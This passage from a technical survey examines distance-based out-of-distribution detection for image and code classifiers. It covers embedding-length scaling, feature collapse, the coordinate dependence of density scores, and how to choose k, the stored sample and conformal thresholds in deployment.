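
This effect also occurs away from the exact centre. In the 512-dimensional example, an OOD embedding that points in a random direction but is half as long as an ID embedding is about 23 from its 50th neighbour. For an ID embedding that distance is about 29, so the OOD embedding ranks as more familiar.

Sun and colleagues observed that real OOD embeddings are shorter than ID ones, and that ID embeddings can therefore be far from one another. They report that scaling every embedding to length 1 improved FPR95 by 61.05% on ImageNet with their contrastively trained ResNet-50. They don't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative reduction, but FPR95 was 38.47% with scaling, so it must have been about 99% without scaling in either case. Random guessing would give an FPR95 of 95%, so the unscaled k-NN distance did worse than guessing.

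This happened even though the network was trained to make its classes compact. The contrastive loss compares directions, so it probably does little to make lengths agree within a class.

Short embeddings are also a plausible explanation for the reversal on house numbers. Bahri and colleagues, who found it, did not scale their embeddings, while Sun and colleagues did and saw no reversal. The two tests also differed in other ways, so this is not proof. Glow's reversal on the same pair suggests that something about the images contributes, and Morningstar and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes that reversal to the images' complexity.

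Scaling removes length from the comparison, so being short no longer makes an embedding score as familiar, but it also discards information that could identify short embeddings as OOD. In the example, the ID and OOD embeddings both point in random directions, so after scaling they have the same distribution, and AUROC rises from about 0% to 50%. Length alone would have separated the two groups perfectly. To use length after scaling, a detector has to include it as a separate term.

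Scaling does not fill the empty centre of a class either. Suppose a class mean has length 1 and the class's embeddings scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of the 512 coordinates. After scaling, two images of the class are typically about 0.58 apart, but an OOD input that points exactly along the class mean is only about 0.42 from each of them.

### Feature collapse

If a network maps an OOD image to the same embedding as an ID image, any score computed from that embedding will be the same for both, however much training data there is. This is usually called feature collapse. It happens because a classifier isn't trained to keep information that doesn't help separate its classes.

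Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. Dogs share most of the features that distinguish cats from airplanes and trucks, and their embeddings overlapped with those of the cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from ID images with an AUROC of 53.7%.

Collapse can also make it hard to detect inputs that look nothing like the training data. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) studied networks trained on images of a single kind, such as microscope slides of tissue or satellite photographs. When all the training images are tissue slides, their shared look doesn't help distinguish the classes.

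They illustrate the mechanism with a linear model. Let the label y be 1 or −1, and let the input be x = y·a + s, where a is a fixed direction and s is variation unrelated to the label. The network computes z = Ax and classifies from z, with a penalty on large weights. Any part of A that responds to directions perpendicular to a increases the penalty without improving the classification, so the best A ignores those directions. An OOD input that differs from an ID input by a shift δ perpendicular to a then has the same embedding, because Aδ = 0.

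Real networks come close to this. Yang and colleagues measured the effective rank of the embeddings, which is roughly the number of directions that carry most of the variance. The embeddings had 2,048 dimensions, but for six of their eight datasets the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. On the satellite images, for example, the embeddings from a network trained on seven classes had an effective rank of about 8.

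They also prove an upper bound of ε + 4τ² on the average difference between the k-NN distances of ID and OOD inputs. Here τ² bounds the average squared length of the part of an embedding that lies outside the class directions, and ε is the difference between ID and OOD inputs within those directions. The second term should be proportional to τ rather than τ², because an OOD embedding at a distance τ from a densely sampled set of ID embeddings has a k-NN distance of about τ.

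More importantly, a small difference can still give a perfect ranking. In that same case, ID inputs have k-NN distances close to zero, so AUROC is close to 100% however small τ is. The bound shows that collapse makes the signal weak in absolute terms, but detection depends on how strong the signal is relative to the variation among ID inputs.

The embeddings still carried some information that separates OOD from ID images. In 28 of 30 tests on the six collapsed datasets, OOD embeddings had a larger share of their length outside the class directions than ID embeddings did.

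### Putting the lost features back

Yang and colleagues restore some of the missing information during training. They use DINOv2, which was trained on varied images, as a teacher. They take the teacher's embedding of each training image, remove the directions that separate the classes, and train the classifier to predict the remainder as well as the label. They use the teacher only during training.

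They tested inputs from other domains, such as a house number shown to a tissue classifier, and inputs from the same domain whose classes they had left out of training. The table gives FPR95 averaged over the eight datasets. As in OpenOOD, this is the share of ID images wrongly flagged.

| Network | Score | Other domains | Unseen classes, same domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | k-NN distance | 34.98% | 70.28% |
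| ResNet-50 with teacher | k-NN distance | 22.71% | 68.39% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | k-NN distance | 44.39% | 64.68% |
| ResNet-50 | Mahalanobis | 25.55% | 70.12% |
| ResNet-50 with teacher | Mahalanobis | 13.94% | 59.07% |
| DINOv2, unmodified | Mahalanobis | 1.09% | 81.21% |

(The text of the paper gives 20.06% for k-NN distance with a teacher on other domains, which doesn't match its table.)

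With a teacher, the k-NN distance improved by 12 points on other domains but only 2 points on unseen classes. The Mahalanobis distance did better than k-NN on other domains both with and without the teacher. That fits the idea that a weak signal survives, because the Mahalanobis distance magnifies directions in which ID embeddings vary little.

DINOv2 on its own detected other domains almost perfectly but was the worst at detecting unseen classes. An embedding that captures the general look of an image may lack the information that separates one class from another, and changing the score cannot supply it.

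Another remedy is to limit how much the network can shrink the distance between two inputs, as Mukhoti and colleagues did in their experiment on ambiguous digits.

### Compact classes and extreme embeddings

In tests by Sun and colleagues, contrastive training cut the FPR95 of k-NN distance by more than half on CIFAR-10, but in tests by Yang and colleagues on other domains, it raised FPR95 by 9 points. One explanation is that the compact classes it produces help when OOD inputs differ from the training data in features the network needs to tell the classes apart, and hurt when they differ in features it doesn't need. CIFAR-10's classes range from frogs to ships, so a network has to keep varied features to distinguish them.

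*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) reports further evidence that compact classes can hurt OOD detection. On CIFAR-10, CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls each embedding towards the mean of its class, raised classification accuracy from 93.11% to 93.40% but lowered the average AUROC over three OOD datasets from 94.83% to 93.66%.

This is weak evidence. Ray compared one training run of each version. Over five runs, the version with CenterLoss had a standard deviation of 0.85 points, so a gap of 1.17 points could easily be chance. The score also came from a small network that combined a Mahalanobis distance with two other measurements, not from k-NN distance. That network was trained on 5,000 house numbers and some random noise, and house numbers and noise were two of the three OOD datasets in the test.

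Training embeddings with extreme feature values, meaning values far from the mean, can also make a near-OOD input look familiar. In the feature that Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the extreme training values were closer on average to near-OOD inputs than to ID inputs.

Their remedy is to clip the reference set. For each coordinate, they find the distance from the mean within which a chosen percentage of training values fall, and they move any value beyond that limit back to it. This lowered the FPR95 of k-NN distance on iNaturalist by 5.65 points, from 30.40%, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

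Liu and colleagues call iNaturalist near-OOD, but the current version of OpenOOD lists it as far-OOD, so the result is weak evidence about the near-OOD inputs that k-NN distance handles worst. Clipping also changes almost every embedding in the reference set, not just a few outliers. If it affects 5% of the values in each coordinate, as in their simulation, an embedding of 2,048 numbers has about 100 clipped on average. The gain may therefore come from changing the whole reference set rather than from clipping the extreme images in particular.

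### Density depends on the coordinates

Anything that stretches or squeezes the space changes the density, because it changes the volumes. In one dimension, if y = g(x) for an increasing function g, then

p_Y(y) = p_X(x) / g′(x)

Suppose that x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The density is 0.6 at x = 0.3 and 1.8 at x = 0.9, so the second point looks more familiar. Describing the same data by other coordinates gives different answers:

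| Coordinate | Density at x = 0.3 | Density at x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.60 | 1.80 |
| x² | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| x³ | 2.22 | 0.74 |

Squaring x makes the two points equally familiar, and cubing it reverses which one is more familiar. Cubing loses no information, since x can be recovered from x³, and it keeps the points in the same order along the line. With enough data, the k-NN distance would follow the density, so its ranking of the two points would reverse as well.

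A classifier's predictions don't determine a unique set of coordinates for its embeddings. Suppose all the training embeddings lie close to the origin, with input A at (2, 0) and input B at (0, 3). The k-NN distance is about 2 for A and 3 for B, so A ranks as more familiar. Doubling the first feature in every embedding and halving the final layer's weights on it leaves every logit and prediction unchanged. But A's distance is now about 4 while B's is still about 3, so A ranks as less familiar than B.

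Scaling embeddings to length 1 does not remove this dependence, because doubling one feature also changes an embedding's direction. The Mahalanobis distance would not change in the example, because the covariance changes along with the features. It does change under a nonlinear transformation, such as cubing each feature.

The ratio p_out(x)/p(x), by contrast, is the same in all coordinates, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor. A density score omits p_out(x), so this factor does not cancel.

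### What if OOD inputs are uniform?

In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) accept that density depends on the coordinates, but argue that it can still be the best possible score. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no ranking has a higher AUROC than the ranking by p_out(x)/p(x). If OOD inputs are uniform over the region where ID inputs occur, p_out is constant there, so the best ranking treats inputs with lower p(x) as more likely to be OOD. Sun and colleagues' theorem relies on nearly the same assumption.

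The argument is correct, but it assumes that OOD inputs are uniformly distributed. In the example above, OOD inputs that are uniform in x are not uniform in x³, so the assumption can hold in at most one of these two coordinate systems. Järve and colleagues suggest that there may always be a transformation that makes the OOD inputs uniform, and leave this to future work.

In one dimension, such a transformation is easy to find if the OOD distribution is continuous. It replaces each x with the share of OOD inputs below it. The ID density in the new coordinates is then p(x)/p_out(x), so the density score becomes optimal, but only because the transformation has brought p_out into the score. Someone who knew p_out well enough to do this could use the ratio directly.

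Real OOD inputs don't look uniform in the usual coordinates either. If they were spread uniformly over the unit sphere of embeddings, each would be nearly at right angles to almost every training embedding. In 512 dimensions, its 50th nearest training embedding would be between about 1.3 and 1.4 away. In any reasonably trained classifier, ID images have neighbours of their own class much closer than that, so detection would be almost perfect. Near-OOD inputs are hard to detect, which is evidence that they concentrate near the training data.

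To test density in practice, Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the 512-number embeddings of ResNet-18 networks from OpenOOD. A diffusion model can give a numerical estimate of log p(x) for each embedding. They compared it with k-NN distance, with a Gaussian that treats all features as independent, and with a Gaussian kernel estimate of fixed width. The AUROCs were:

| ID dataset | OOD inputs | Diffusion density | k-NN distance | Independent Gaussian | Fixed-width kernel |
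|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 87.29% | 90.64% | 69.24% | 59.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 91.74% | 92.96% | 75.40% | 60.75% |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 76.23% | 80.18% | 70.48% | 55.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 79.38% | 82.40% | 67.21% | 55.25% |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 52.24% | 81.57% | 70.89% | 50.72% |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 63.83% | 93.16% | 77.19% | 50.82% |

Järve and colleagues conclude that embeddings are suitable for density-based detection. This conclusion is reasonable for CIFAR-10, where the diffusion density came within 4 points of k-NN distance. But on ImageNet-200, the diffusion density did much worse than even the independent Gaussian, and they suspect the diffusion model was too small for 200 classes.

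If the OOD inputs were uniformly distributed and the density estimate were accurate, no other score could do better than the density estimate. The k-NN distance did better in all six comparisons, so at least one of those conditions failed. The experiment can't show which, especially on ImageNet-200.

The last column probably doesn't show that an adaptive width improves AUROC by 20 to 40 points. The bandwidth search gave 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for the other two datasets. If the features had variance 1, two embeddings would be about 32 apart on average, so these kernels are narrow enough to rank inputs mainly by nearest-neighbour distance, which is similar to ranking them by k-NN distance.

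A more likely cause is the length of the embeddings. The k-NN method scales each embedding to length 1, while Järve and colleagues describe only shifting and rescaling the data to mean 0 and variance 1. Sun and colleagues' k-NN result without scaling to length 1 was just as poor. Running the kernel estimate on embeddings of length 1 would show whether length is the cause.

### Is distance the wrong question?

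Li and colleagues argue from such failures that distance scores in general measure whether an input's features are far from those seen in training, whereas the user wants to know whether the input comes from a different distribution. When a classifier is trained only on ID classes, there is no particular reason to expect it to learn features that make the two match.

They divide the errors of distance scores into two parts, one of which comes from features that are the same for ID and OOD inputs. To measure this part, they trained a linear classifier on embeddings labelled as ID or OOD, for four ImageNet networks and three OOD datasets. Even with these labels, the classifier could not cleanly separate the harder OOD datasets from the ID data. They treat its remaining error as a lower bound on the error of any score based on the same features.

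The limit applies only to linear rules, so that claim is too strong. For example, no flat boundary can separate the empty centre of a cloud from the points all around it, but a rule based on distance from the centre separates them perfectly. An OOD group that lies between the ID classes could therefore be detectable even if the linear classifier fails to separate it from them.

The other part of the error comes from features that don't help distinguish ID from OOD inputs. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis to ID and OOD embeddings together and kept the number of components, from 32 to 256, that gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the two vision transformers, it nearly closed the gap to the linear classifier.

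However, the components were chosen using OOD data, and the best ones for one OOD dataset were bad for others. With one of the transformers, the 32 components that most improved detection of unseen ImageNet-style classes made detection of textures and iNaturalist images considerably worse. As with the ratio p_out(x)/p(x), the best score depends on what the OOD inputs are like.

However, Shin and Kim's gains on near-OOD inputs showed that one can find some of the relevant directions without OOD data. Li and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis distance rather than k-NN, so the size of each part of the error may differ for k-NN.

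The objection is strongest for near-OOD inputs. For far-OOD inputs, the two questions often have the same answer, so k-NN distance often detects them well, though this isn't guaranteed. Changing what the network learns can make the answers agree more often. Yang and colleagues did this for other domains, but only by using a teacher that had learned from images far beyond the training set. Even then, their best result on unseen classes required flagging 59% of ID images as OOD to catch 95% of the OOD images.

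## How should the threshold, the neighbour count and the stored sample be chosen in deployment?

Using the detector in the running example requires choosing k, which training embeddings to store, and a threshold. These choices mostly affect how many false alarms the detector raises and for which classes.

### Choosing k

A small k makes the score noisy, while a large k can exceed the size of a rare class. Suppose only 30 stored images belong to a rare class. If k is 50, at least 20 of the nearest neighbours of any image in that class must come from other classes. The k-NN distance then measures the gap between classes, and the detector may flag even a typical member of the rare class. With k = 10, all the neighbours can come from the class itself.

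Sun and colleagues tried ten values of k between 1 and 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. These datasets have 5,000, 500 and about 1,000 training images per class, so the best k ranged from 1% to about 100% of the class size. Class size therefore gives a rough ceiling for k but doesn't determine the best value. When they stored only 1% of ImageNet, about ten images per class, the best k was 10.

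Other tests favour a single neighbour. Bahri and colleagues found that AUROC fell steadily, but only slightly, as k grew, and they recommend k = 1. Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) found a much larger effect in *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, where they used average similarity to the k nearest training examples to detect unfamiliar program code. The best average AUROC was 73.9% with k = 1, 67.6% with k = 10 and 59.8% with k = 100. Their explanation is that a piece of code is familiar if it matches even one recurring pattern in the training data. If each pattern occurs only a few times, it acts like a very small class, and a larger k includes neighbours from outside it.

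One can check whether k is too large for some classes without OOD data, by computing the share of held-out ID images that the detector flags in each class for several values of k. If that share rises in the rare classes as k grows, the neighbours are probably coming from other classes.

### Storing fewer embeddings

The 50,000 embeddings of the running example take about 100 MB at four bytes per number, and all of ImageNet, at 2,048 numbers per image, takes about 10 GB. Sun and colleagues, using a contrastively trained ImageNet network, needed 10.47 milliseconds per image when they searched the full set and 7.04 when they searched 1% of it. Softmax confidence on an ordinarily trained network of the same design also took 7.04 milliseconds, so searching the 1% sample added no measurable time. Using that sample instead of the full set raised FPR95 only from 38.47% to 39.18%.

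Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025), in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, report the memory and time that their method, Embedding Density, needs on an ordinary laptop processor. It stores one 768-number embedding for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. The embeddings take up 3.8 GB, and other stored statistics bring the total to about 8 GB, compared with about 400 MB for a Mahalanobis score. An approximate neighbour search takes 3 milliseconds per image and computing the embedding takes 50, so a faster search would barely change the total time in a system like theirs, which runs a separate network to get the embedding.

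Memory is therefore the better reason to store fewer embeddings. Random sampling is risky when classes differ in size, because a 1% sample keeps only about three images from a class of 300. Sampling each class separately, with a minimum number per class, avoids this. It also gives rare classes a larger share of the reference set, which changes the density that the score estimates. This is usually desirable, because a rare class is still in-distribution.

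An approximate search can also miss a true neighbour, which makes the k-NN distance slightly too long. The threshold should come from distances computed with the same search method, so that it allows for these errors.

### Setting the threshold on held-out data

Setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of r_k over the training images makes it too low, because each training image is in the reference set and so counts as its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero. With k = 1, every training image has a distance of zero, so the threshold is also zero and the detector flags practically every new image. With k = 50, the error is much smaller, because r_k is the distance to the 49th other neighbour instead of the 50th.

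Leave-one-out distances correct this by excluding each training image from the reference set when computing its own distance. As Bahri and colleagues note, this needs no special search, because the leave-one-out distance to the k-th neighbour equals the distance to the (k+1)-th neighbour in the full set.

However, the network was trained on these images, so it may place them closer together than new images of the same classes, even if they are left out of the reference set. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured the effect of calibrating on training data in 96 settings with image, text and document encoders. A threshold meant to flag 10% of ID inputs flagged 19.4% when set on training data and 10.0% when set on held-out ID data. The cause was a difference in spread between the training and test features, and shifting the training features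 to the new mean did not help.

The threshold should come from in-distribution images that were in neither the network's training data nor the reference set. Holding out a thousand images for this before training would take only 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set.

### Conformal p-values

Conformal p-values turn held-out distances into a false-alarm rate with a guarantee. Suppose there are m held-out images, called the calibration set. For a new input x,

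p(x) = (1 + number of calibration images with a k-NN distance of at least r_k(x)) / (m + 1)

If m is 999 and 19 of the calibration images are at least as far from their 50th neighbour as x is from its own, p(x) is 20/1,000, or 0.02. A detector that flags inputs with p(x) ≤ 0.05 would flag x. The same detector flags any input whose distance to its 50th neighbour exceeds the 50th-longest calibration distance, so that distance is its threshold.

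*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) states the guarantee that, for a new ID input, the probability that p(x) ≤ t is at most t. This holds because an ID x and the calibration images are m + 1 draws from the same distribution, so r_k(x) is equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1 distances. The chance that it is among the longest 5% is therefore 5%.

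This guarantee holds for any score in any number of dimensions, however poor the underlying density estimate. But it covers only false alarms, so a score that gave every input the same value would satisfy it by never flagging anything.

The argument requires the data to be exchangeable. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024), in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*, define this to mean that reordering the data does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but calibration images from last year may not be exchangeable with this year's inputs.

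The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, and an operator has only one. Bates and colleagues warn that an unlucky set can make the false-alarm rate too high for as long as the set is in use. For a 5% target, the standard deviation of the actual rate is about 2.2 percentage points with 99 calibration images, 0.7 with 999 and 0.2 with 9,999. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that are valid for a given calibration set with a chosen probability, such as 90%, but tests that use them sometimes detect fewer outliers.

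*ConformalGuard* (2026) applies conformal calibration to language models used as classifiers and compares it with other ways of setting the threshold. With a target of 1%, the other thresholds missed by about 1.2 percentage points on average, while conformal calibration stayed within the target.

When data are too scarce to set any aside, one can calibrate on leave-one-out distances, though the p-values are then only approximate, with no exact guarantee. Hennhöfer and Preisach tested this with k-NN scores on small tabular datasets. On one dataset of 223 examples, the share of outliers detected rose from 7% with a separate calibration set to 60% with leave-one-out, and the share of false alarms among the flags stayed below the 10% target. The tests used no trained network, so they don't address the problem of embeddings fitted to the training images.

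### One threshold or one per class?

In the earlier example, trucks and birds are equally common and have typical distances of 0.2 and 0.5. A single threshold that flags 5% of ID images will probably flag about 10% of birds and almost no trucks. It will also accept the OOD image near the trucks, which has a distance of 0.4. A separate threshold for each class can flag that image while flagging only about 5% of each class.

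The true class of a new input is unknown, so the detector has to use the threshold for the predicted class. The calibration images should also be grouped by predicted class, not by label, so that the conformal guarantee holds within each group.

Rare classes limit this approach. Hennhöfer and Preisach point out that the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of calibration images in the class. With 15 images, the smallest p-value is 1/16, or 6.25%, so at a 5% level the detector would never flag anything assigned to that class. It needs at least 19 images to flag anything at that level. With exactly 19, the threshold is the largest of their distances, and there is a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) that the true false-alarm rate for the class is above 10%.

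*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) addresses a related problem in which the groups are configurations of a model. It calibrates each configuration separately and uses the largest threshold for all of them, which protects every group but is deliberately conservative. Applied to classes, this rule would use the birds' threshold for an OOD image near the trucks and accept it. The shared threshold could also be noisy, because the largest threshold may come from the rarest class.

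A reasonable compromise is to give each common class its own threshold and pool the rare classes, preferably with others whose typical distances are similar. The pooled group keeps its 5% rate on average, but not in every class.

### How many flags are correct?

Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the detector has an FPR95 of 30%. It catches 70 of the 100 OOD inputs, but it also flags 5% of the 9,900 ID inputs, which is 495 false alarms. Only 70 of the 565 flags are correct, or about one in eight.

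The same detector looks very different when OOD inputs are more or less common:

| Share of inputs that are OOD | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7 | 500 | 1.4% |
| 1% | 70 | 495 | 12% |
| 10% | 700 | 450 | 61% |

A better score barely helps at this threshold, because even if the detector caught all 100 OOD inputs in the 1% case, only one flag in six would be correct. Reducing false alarms helps more. If a stricter threshold flagged 1% of ID inputs and still caught 50 of the OOD inputs, there would be 99 false alarms, and about one flag in three would be correct. *ConformalGuard* makes the same point about email screening, where a false-positive rate of 1% can send 500 legitimate messages a day to human reviewers.

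An operator can also directly limit the false discovery rate, which is the average share of flags that are wrong. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this for a batch of N inputs. It sorts their p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position j at which the p-value is at most jα/N, and flags the first j inputs. On average, at most a share α of the flags are then wrong. Bates and colleagues proved that this bound holds even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration set, which makes the usual proof for independent p-values inapplicable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats this dependence at length.

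The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs a large calibration set. Suppose 100 of N = 10,000 inputs are OOD and the target false discovery rate is α = 10%. With 999 calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, and the procedure flags an input with that p-value only if it also flags at least 99 others. About 10 ID inputs would have that p-value by chance, so about 90 of the 100 OOD inputs would have to be farther out than every calibration image. With 9,999 calibration images, about 9 would be enough.

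### Does the score predict the classifier's errors?

Operators often care more about whether a prediction is right than about where the input came from. Kazanskii and Kasianov tested a rule that accepts an ImageNet classifier's prediction only if at least N stored training images lie within a distance L of the input. This is the same as putting a threshold on the k-NN distance with k = N. They chose N and L using labelled images.

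They report accuracy as a function of coverage, the share of predictions accepted. Their summary measure is the average gain in accuracy between 10% and 100% coverage, as a fraction of the largest possible gain. A value of 0 means that filtering didn't help, and 1 means that every accepted prediction was correct. For DeiT-Base, a vision transformer, with embeddings from DINOv2, the results were:

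| Test images | Accuracy without filtering | Normalised gain | Implied average accuracy with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (a newer test set with the same classes) | 69.6% | 0.45 | about 83% |
| ObjectNet (everyday objects in unusual settings) | 26.9% | 0.21 | about 43% |

The normalised gain was less than half as large on ObjectNet, where accuracy had much more room to improve, but in percentage points filtering helped about equally on both datasets. Most of the accepted predictions on ObjectNet were still wrong, so a short distance to the training data did not make a prediction reliable. The gain on ObjectNet also varied widely between groups of classes. Kazanskii and Kasianov don't report how well softmax confidence would have filtered the same predictions, so the test doesn't show that distance is the better filter.

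The same embeddings separated ImageNet-V2 images from ImageNet images poorly, with an AUROC of 58.7%. A score can therefore help to predict errors within a dataset even if it is nearly useless for detecting a change of dataset.

Ievtushenko and colleagues found a weaker relationship. Their classifiers predict whether a C or C++ function contains a security flaw. The test set pairs each flawed function with its repaired version, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. They sorted 1,690 test functions by distance to the nearest training example and divided them into ten equal bins. The accuracy of their classifier based on CodeBERT, a small language model for code, fell from 83.4% in the nearest bin to 47.9% in the farthest.

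The distance is a weaker signal than this difference suggests. It ranked errors above correct predictions with an AUROC of only 59.3%, and much of the difference comes from the nearest bin. Accuracy was 71.6% over the nearest three bins, which implies about 66% in the second and third. Over the farthest four, it was 53.4%. Correct and incorrect predictions were therefore often at similar distances outside the nearest tenth. An operator who accepted only the nearest three bins would discard 70% of the predictions, and more than a quarter of those accepted would still be wrong.

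The CodeBERT distances were also related to some extent to the accuracy of a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder. Its accuracy fell from 68.0% in the nearest bin to 53.9% in the farthest, while its average confidence fell only from about 81% to 78%, so confidence alone would have given little sign of the drop. But distance was not a good predictor of the model's errors either, with an AUROC of just 55.6%.

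Even if the score does well on an OOD benchmark, it makes sense to separately measure how well it predicts the classifier's errors, using labelled ID inputs and any labelled inputs from new conditions.

### Drift and false alarms

Inputs farther from the training data are not always harder to classify. In the tests by Ievtushenko and colleagues, functions with flaws disclosed in 2024, later than those in the training data, were the farthest away on average. Accuracy on them was 57.4%, compared with 51.7% on functions that were closer but came from software projects absent from the training data. A distance-based detector would therefore raise more alarms about the newer code, although the classifier was wrong more often on the unfamiliar projects.

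A small drift can cause many false alarms. Suppose ID distances are normally distributed with mean 0.30 and standard deviation 0.05, so a threshold of 0.382 flags 5% of ID inputs. If a new camera adds 0.03 to every distance, the detector flags 15% of them, even if the classifier is as accurate as before.

The conformal guarantee no longer holds after such a change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists the options as collecting calibration data from the new conditions, modelling the shift, or accepting that the guarantee doesn't apply.

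A rise in alarms is a reason to investigate, but it can come from either harmless drift or an influx of OOD inputs. Balachandran proves that no method can always tell the two apart without labels, because they can produce exactly the same stream of data. Someone therefore has to look at a sample of the flagged inputs. The detector needs updating if most of them belong to the known classes and the classifier labels them correctly, but it is working if most of them are OOD.

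### When to refresh the reference set

The quickest update is to recalibrate the threshold on recent labelled ID inputs. In the camera example, this raises the threshold from 0.382 to 0.412 and brings the false alarm rate back to 5%. But the detector now accepts every input with a distance between those values, including OOD inputs that it used to reject.

Adding recent ID images to the reference set is more selective, because it shortens distances only near the new images. With k = 50, an image from the new camera gets a short distance only once the set contains about 50 similar images, while with k = 1 a single one is enough. Any change to the reference set requires a new threshold, computed from images that are not in it. Retraining the network also requires recomputing all the stored embeddings.

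There is little reason to refresh the stored sample on a fixed schedule if the false-alarm rate is steady. Balachandran found that adding thousands of genuine in-distribution points to the sample changed AUROC by less than half a percentage point.

Automatically refreshing the stored sample with unlabelled inputs is risky because the detector's mistakes enter the sample and affect later decisions. Balachandran tested detectors that add the most familiar-looking inputs to a store of ID examples, and others that add the least familiar-looking inputs to a store of OOD examples. When OOD inputs were uncommon and came in bursts, the detectors that stored ID examples lost 2.6 points of AUROC on average, and those that stored OOD examples lost 16.3. More than 90% of the examples stored as OOD were ID. A safer procedure compares each candidate with a fixed set of verified ID examples.

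These checks all concern inputs that arise in ordinary use, and inputs crafted on purpose to mislead the detector need separate testing.
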